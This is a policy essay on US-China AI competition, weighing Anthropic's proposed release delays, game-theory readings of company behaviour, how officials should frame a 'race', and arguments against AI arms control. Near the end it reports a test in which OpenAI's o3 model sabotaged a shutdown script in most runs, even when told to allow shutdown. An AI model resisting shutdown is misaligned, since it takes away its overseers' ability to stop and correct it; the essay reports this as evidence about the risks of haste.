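Someone who thinks the outcome is safer if Anthropic stays near the front can reject that conclusion. But Anthropic recommends a delay of 60 to 90 days when the same rule binds its rivals, and will accept only 14 days when it doesn't. That four- to sixfold difference is useful evidence because it measures how much competition affects the delay Anthropic supports.

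### What Washington and Beijing did

The governments could have removed most of the obstacles that the companies named. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting, and reports that the administration was considering giving the commitments legal force.

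Amodei says the accord encouraged measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. That helps with his first step, but the accord did not set a pace. On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law.

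Anthropic has asked for a strong law. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called in September for mandatory tests of frontier models, government power to block unsafe ones and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Amodei's November outline adds risk assessments, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards, a vaguer proposal that commits OpenAI to less.

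The US and Chinese governments took small steps toward cooperation on AI, none of which limits how fast either country develops it. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. After the talks in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

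Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script, and in December Gao Wen rejected American calls to slow down. But the plan combined cooperation on safety with continued chip controls and aimed to preserve the American lead, so the Chinese government could have rejected it even if it were willing to accept an equal slowdown.

Lifland proposes a more revealing offer. America would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause would use up part of a lead of 6 to 12 months, but making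 the offer is the only way to find out how Beijing would respond.

### Scoring the predictions

Anthropic made the offer, so the real test is how the companies that received it respond. Only OpenAI has clearly responded in kind, by admitting evaluators after Anthropic did. The assurance game predicts this conditional behaviour, but OpenAI's response concerns monitoring, not speed. Amodei announced Anthropic's more demanding steps on November 30, so by early December its rivals had had less than a week to match them.

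The prisoner's dilemma fits more of the record than the assurance game does. The leaders of three companies voiced agreement, but their companies kept releasing products, and Anthropic offered to do far less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company would slow down alone if doing so set it back. The six-week delay is therefore evidence against that model, though only weak evidence if Lifland is right about how few days are lost. The two games will be easier to tell apart if a rival voluntarily adopts a longer wait. In an assurance game, Anthropic would probably follow, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would probably praise the rival and keep its own wait at 14 days.

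The view that the companies' claims were only an excuse has less support. Amodei named his obstacles at the start and hasn't invented new ones, and Altman dismissed one that he could have used as an excuse. The White House's claims look more like an excuse. The usual argument against restraint was that rivals wouldn't accept it, yet Trump still opposed robust regulation after his country's leading developers had asked to slow down together. Trump could reply that China was always the rival that mattered, and an incident hotline does little to resolve that concern.

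There is least evidence that belief was driving the race. If it was, the heads of these companies should now expect one another to move more slowly, but nobody has published what they expect. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI, which suggests it doesn't expect them to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. If so, a slowdown at Anthropic should eventually make its competitors feel less pressure to race, but only if they notice it and believe it will last.

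Other changes could explain much of what the companies did. The summer's security incidents made AI look more dangerous, and a company that sees more risk can find it best to slow down even if it doesn't expect its rivals to do the same. Amodei says his concern came from the incidents and the speed of progress. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. A company might hold back a model because it thinks the model is unsafe, and to the public that delay would look the same as one made to keep an agreement with rivals.

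Share sales also changed the incentives. Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion on November 19. When Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, a fall in the share price could no longer reduce the proceeds. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which may have eased the pressure to impress investors.

Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. They rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading has many causes, but if investors reward restraint, then restraint is a less costly signal than it appears and should reassure rivals less.

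Three months is also short compared with the time it takes to plan and train a frontier model. Suppose someone thought in September that an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma were equally likely, with a 50 percent chance of no measurable slowdown by December in an assurance game and a 90 percent chance in a prisoner's dilemma. Having seen no slowdown, that person should now put the probability of an assurance game at about 36 percent. That is a real change, but an event such as OpenAI matching the waiting period could easily reverse it. Karpf's prediction gets its first serious test in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training.

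## How to describe competition accurately without provoking more of it

When Anthropic decides in January whether to start training its next model, its spokespeople will have to explain the decision, and officials, legislators and journalists will have to say what it means for the competition. They can mistakenly announce a race or overlook a real one.

| Error | What it costs | Why it is hard to correct |
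|---|---|---|
| Announcing a race that doesn't exist | Lost safety rules, wasted money and perhaps a rival that starts racing | If the rival reacts, the announcement looks right |
| Missing a race that does exist | A rival's lead, and a late start on defences or negotiations | Chip factories and power stations take years to build |

Officials can exaggerate a rival's progress or underestimate it. In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expressed suspicion of current claims of new races in space weapons, AI, cyberwarfare and hypersonic weapons, but insisted that vigilance was still critical. American officials had earlier underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to take ten years to build an atomic bomb.

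If announcing a race that isn't happening does harm F, and failing to announce a real one does harm M, then announcing is the better choice when the probability of a race is above F/(F + M). That threshold is 10 percent if missing a race is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50 percent if the two are equally bad. So two officials can agree completely about what China is doing and still disagree about whether to call it a race, because they weigh the two errors differently.

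Whether to warn of a race also depends on who will hear the warning. Suppose failing to warn of a real race does 9 units of harm. A false warning does 1 unit in a closed briefing, because the rival never hears it, but 6 in a televised speech. The briefing is then justified if the probability of a race is above 10 percent, and the speech if it is above 40 percent. If the speech would also make a real race worse, adding 3 units of harm, its threshold rises to 50 percent. An official who sees a 25 percent chance should therefore brief colleagues and look for more evidence, but shouldn't give the speech. However, outsiders can't challenge claims made in closed briefings, and Altman gave his 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in private.

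### Choices in drafting

A speaker who names the rival and the goal gives listeners something to check. "China" is often too vague, since the evidence that Chinese companies want AGI is much better than the evidence that the Chinese state wants superintelligence. The think tank CEPA asks how anyone would measure who is ahead in an AI race, and how better AI turns into national power. According to *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, David Sacks has said that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its technology, which researchers could at least try to measure. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, keeps the word "race" but expects the country that uses AI most widely to win, even if its rival's models score higher.

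The evidence needs a date because it soon becomes outdated. The American estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply within a few years. Listeners who know the date of an estimate can judge when to ask for a new one. Officials who rely on secret intelligence can't publish it, but they can say how confident they are and when they last checked.

Saying what would change the speaker's mind is harder, because opponents will use it. But leaving it out also invites criticism. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's policy papers to religious dogma, partly for "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". Anthropic could respond by naming a finding that would weaken its case, such as Chinese developers using extra chips to serve customers rather than to train larger models. The best findings to name are ones that a rival can't easily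 fake, such as evidence from an inspected training run rather than claims in a speech.

Nobody can check the prediction that "they will never stop" until someone offers to stop. A developer or official can instead say "we will slow if they verifiably do," which the other side can accept or refuse. The offer concedes little if the speaker slows down only after inspectors have confirmed that the other side has slowed. But the speaker has to mean the offer and have the authority to carry it out. A spokesperson can't make it for a company whose directors would refuse it, and a company that makes it to a competitor may end up in court, as the lawsuit over the September statements shows. It is safer for a company to say that it would support a law slowing all AI companies equally.

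Military, commercial and safety questions also need separate sentences. The AI Action Plan merges the first two when it predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". Commercial rivalry alone wouldn't normally justify dropping safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no part of American car policy is about "winning the car race" with China. A speaker who thinks AI is different because of its military uses should make the claim about those uses and explain how a particular safety rule would affect them.

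### A real claim, rewritten

Vice President JD Vance has raised the concern that if America pauses AI development to work on safety, we could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Arbel and Tokson report. By the rules above, it might read:

> Alibaba and DeepSeek have said they are aiming for AGI. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive estimated that Chinese models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. There is little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence. But if American companies alone stopped for longer than their lead, a Chinese company could reach AGI first, and its government might use that against us. We therefore oppose a pause by America alone, but would accept a pause if China joined it and inspectors could confirm that. We would want to move faster if Beijing began pooling its companies' chips,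 and would worry less about pausing if Chinese progress slowed whenever ours did. We will judge tests before release separately, by what they cost and what dangers they find.

This version loses most of the original's force because it leaves out enslavement and includes a concession that opponents will quote. Most importantly for someone who wants to defeat the bill, a legislator who hears that the lead is 6 to 12 months can ask why six weeks of testing would matter.

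A shorter version restores some of the force: "If we stop alone for a year, a Chinese company could get there first. If China will stop too, and let us check, we should talk." It leaves out the evidence, so the speaker would need to have that ready for the first question.

Both versions offer a pause if inspections confirm that China has stopped, and Vance may not want to make that offer. If he would oppose a pause even then, an accurate rewrite has to include that, and it can no longer give China's refusal to stop as his reason.

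### The case for saying "race"

Some people use the word "race" because they think it is accurate. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told The Hill that "it's an AI arms race" in which America was ahead but China was "not sitting on a treadmill". People who think the word is inaccurate can still see it as useful. Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition* gives it up, partly because American and Chinese developers build on each other's open models, but concedes that it has the "side benefit of motivating a populace to do big things".

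The argument for mobilisation usually starts from Sputnik. CNAS (2021) called for a "new Sputnik spirit" to rally American talent, institutions and research money, and recalled that Congress set up NASA within a year of the launch. The National Science Foundation's budget tripled in one year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* (2025), and a new education act created loans for students of engineering and foreign languages. Much of this was worth having even if the Soviet Union was weaker than Americans feared. On this view, people will pay for basic research only if they fear losing, even when it is sensible anyway. The historian Zuoyue Wang recounts that President Obama tried the same approach in 2011, when he invoked "our generation's Sputnik moment" to ask for money for medical research and clean energy.

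The same words had a different effect in 2025. Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Senate that people were calling DeepSeek's announcement AI's "Sputnik moment" and that America would fall behind if Congress did not lead. Trump then proposed to cut the National Science Foundation by 56 percent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent. Marginal Revolution adds that large technology companies spend over $200 billion a year on research and development, which may offset some of the proposed cuts. Two episodes can't establish the general effect of race language, but they show that it doesn't reliably produce public investment. Sputnik, the successful case, also did harm by helping to make the missile gap believable.

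The argument about holding off a rival is more serious. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make it at length in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, though they defend the race itself more than the word "race". They begin by arguing that China and the United States want different world orders and that AI is a means of getting them, so no treaty about the technology can remove the conflict.

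They think Beijing wants AI arms control for two reasons. China is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. It also intends to cheat, knowing that American law will hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party decides who obeys it in China. They argue that inspectors couldn't prevent this, because the same model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help design proteins without any change an inspector could see.

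Dodge and Hochberg support this with historical examples. Other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective to stop it, and the Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping arms treaties. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, countries shared civilian nuclear technology, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that America should deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way to stay ahead militarily.

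If they are right, a conditional offer is worse than useless. China would accept weak inspections, American politicians who wanted a deal would call them good enough, and only America would slow down. This danger is real, so whoever drafts the offer should state in advance what the inspectors must be able to see. If no inspection could meet that standard, America wouldn't have to slow down.

One weakness in Dodge and Hochberg's case is that they say inspectors can't check or cap computing power, but their own policy depends on controlling who gets it. Export controls don't need China's consent, but they too depend on knowing where the chips are. Dodge and Hochberg describe an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They think better enforcement could close such gaps. If so, some of the same tracking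 could help to verify a limit on large training runs.

They also call the adversaries' intentions "clear", but their evidence, which includes China's record on trade agreements and its planning for an invasion of Taiwan, shows hostility, not a plan to build superintelligence. Nor do they weigh the danger of haste, though they cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Since they take those results seriously, they need to explain why moving as fast as possible is still safer.

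Tough language might deter a rival from entering a race it expects to lose, but only if the rival believes the boast and gives up. When Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, the Americans believed him and built more of their own. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want more precision about China. They complain that the AI Action Plan talks of winning but mentions China only twice, and neither time in connection with Beijing's political goals.

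### Proposals from Cambridge

In their 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked AI researchers to help respond both to the race narrative and to any real race. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. In *AGI*, the slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed areas people could work on immediately: rhetoric, cooperation, models for sharing and openness, global engagement, and precedents. He also raised the possibility of a joint project to develop AGI and a global agreement on sharing its benefits.

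*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning and argued that the race can become a cooperative project only if people stop thinking in terms of in-groups and out-groups. Most officials can't bring that about. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's approach is easier to follow, because an official can describe a rivalry accurately, including what the rivals have in common, without pretending that it has ended.

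In June 2026 Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology on the same problem. Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, accepts that nations will compete over AI but thinks the arms race story makes them do it badly. She says that because nobody knows where the finish line is, the only rule becomes "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

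Harding would rather compare AI to the space race, in which rivals agreed on rules. The United States and the Soviet Union did sign the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before anyone walked on the Moon. But the AI Action Plan uses the same comparison to argue that America must win. *Against the new space race* objects that space race language presents technology as zero-sum and pressures governments to regulate less. A speaker who wants to make Harding's point would do better to cite the treaty without mentioning the race.

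*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) summarises other contributors' proposals to focus on something more useful than winning. Martha Lane Fox, a British peer and entrepreneur, wants institutions and safeguards, and cites aviation as an industry that treats safety as part of the product. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, envoys for the 2025 Paris AI summit, reject the race framing and would judge policy by its results for the public. By contrast, Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, uses Japan's experience to warn that middle-sized powers lose influence if they grow complacent about technological change.

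The most practical proposals are in the economist Diane Coyle's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She thinks the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and that people mistakenly assume countries are in the same kind of fight. She recommends that governments outside the United States and China find out where they depend on foreign suppliers, support open-source models, buy from domestic companies where that builds useful capacity, and enforce competition law. A British minister could do all of this without deciding whether America and China are racing. Her proposals are less useful to an American official who has to say what would happen if China built superintelligence first.

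### Changing the words but not the policy

A government could follow all this advice without changing its spending or chip controls. RAND's model suggests that the incentives to speed up would remain until countries had ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. Better wording can help build that understanding, but it can't replace inspections or limits.

The Trump administration has already shown that policy can differ greatly from rhetoric. In the summer of 2025, it published a plan titled "Winning the Race" and decided to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. That December, it announced that it would also allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent fee, according to Babic and Wong (2026). Chinese officials could learn more about American intentions from those sales than from the plan's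 title.

When Anthropic announced its paper on the two futures for 2028, it used the mild word "competition" to describe relations between the United States and China, but this did not soften the paper's recommendation of tougher measures to slow China down. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and objected that Anthropic could have called for dialogue instead.

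Wording is more likely to matter at home, where it can decide whether a safety bill passes even if chip policy and the budget stay the same. Abroad, it can sway a rival that is close to undecided between going slowly and racing, but only if the rival learns something from it. Beijing would learn more from an offer with a date and a method of inspection than from a change of tone. An official who makes the offer should also say whether America would keep its chip controls after both sides had slowed down, because Beijing would want to know.
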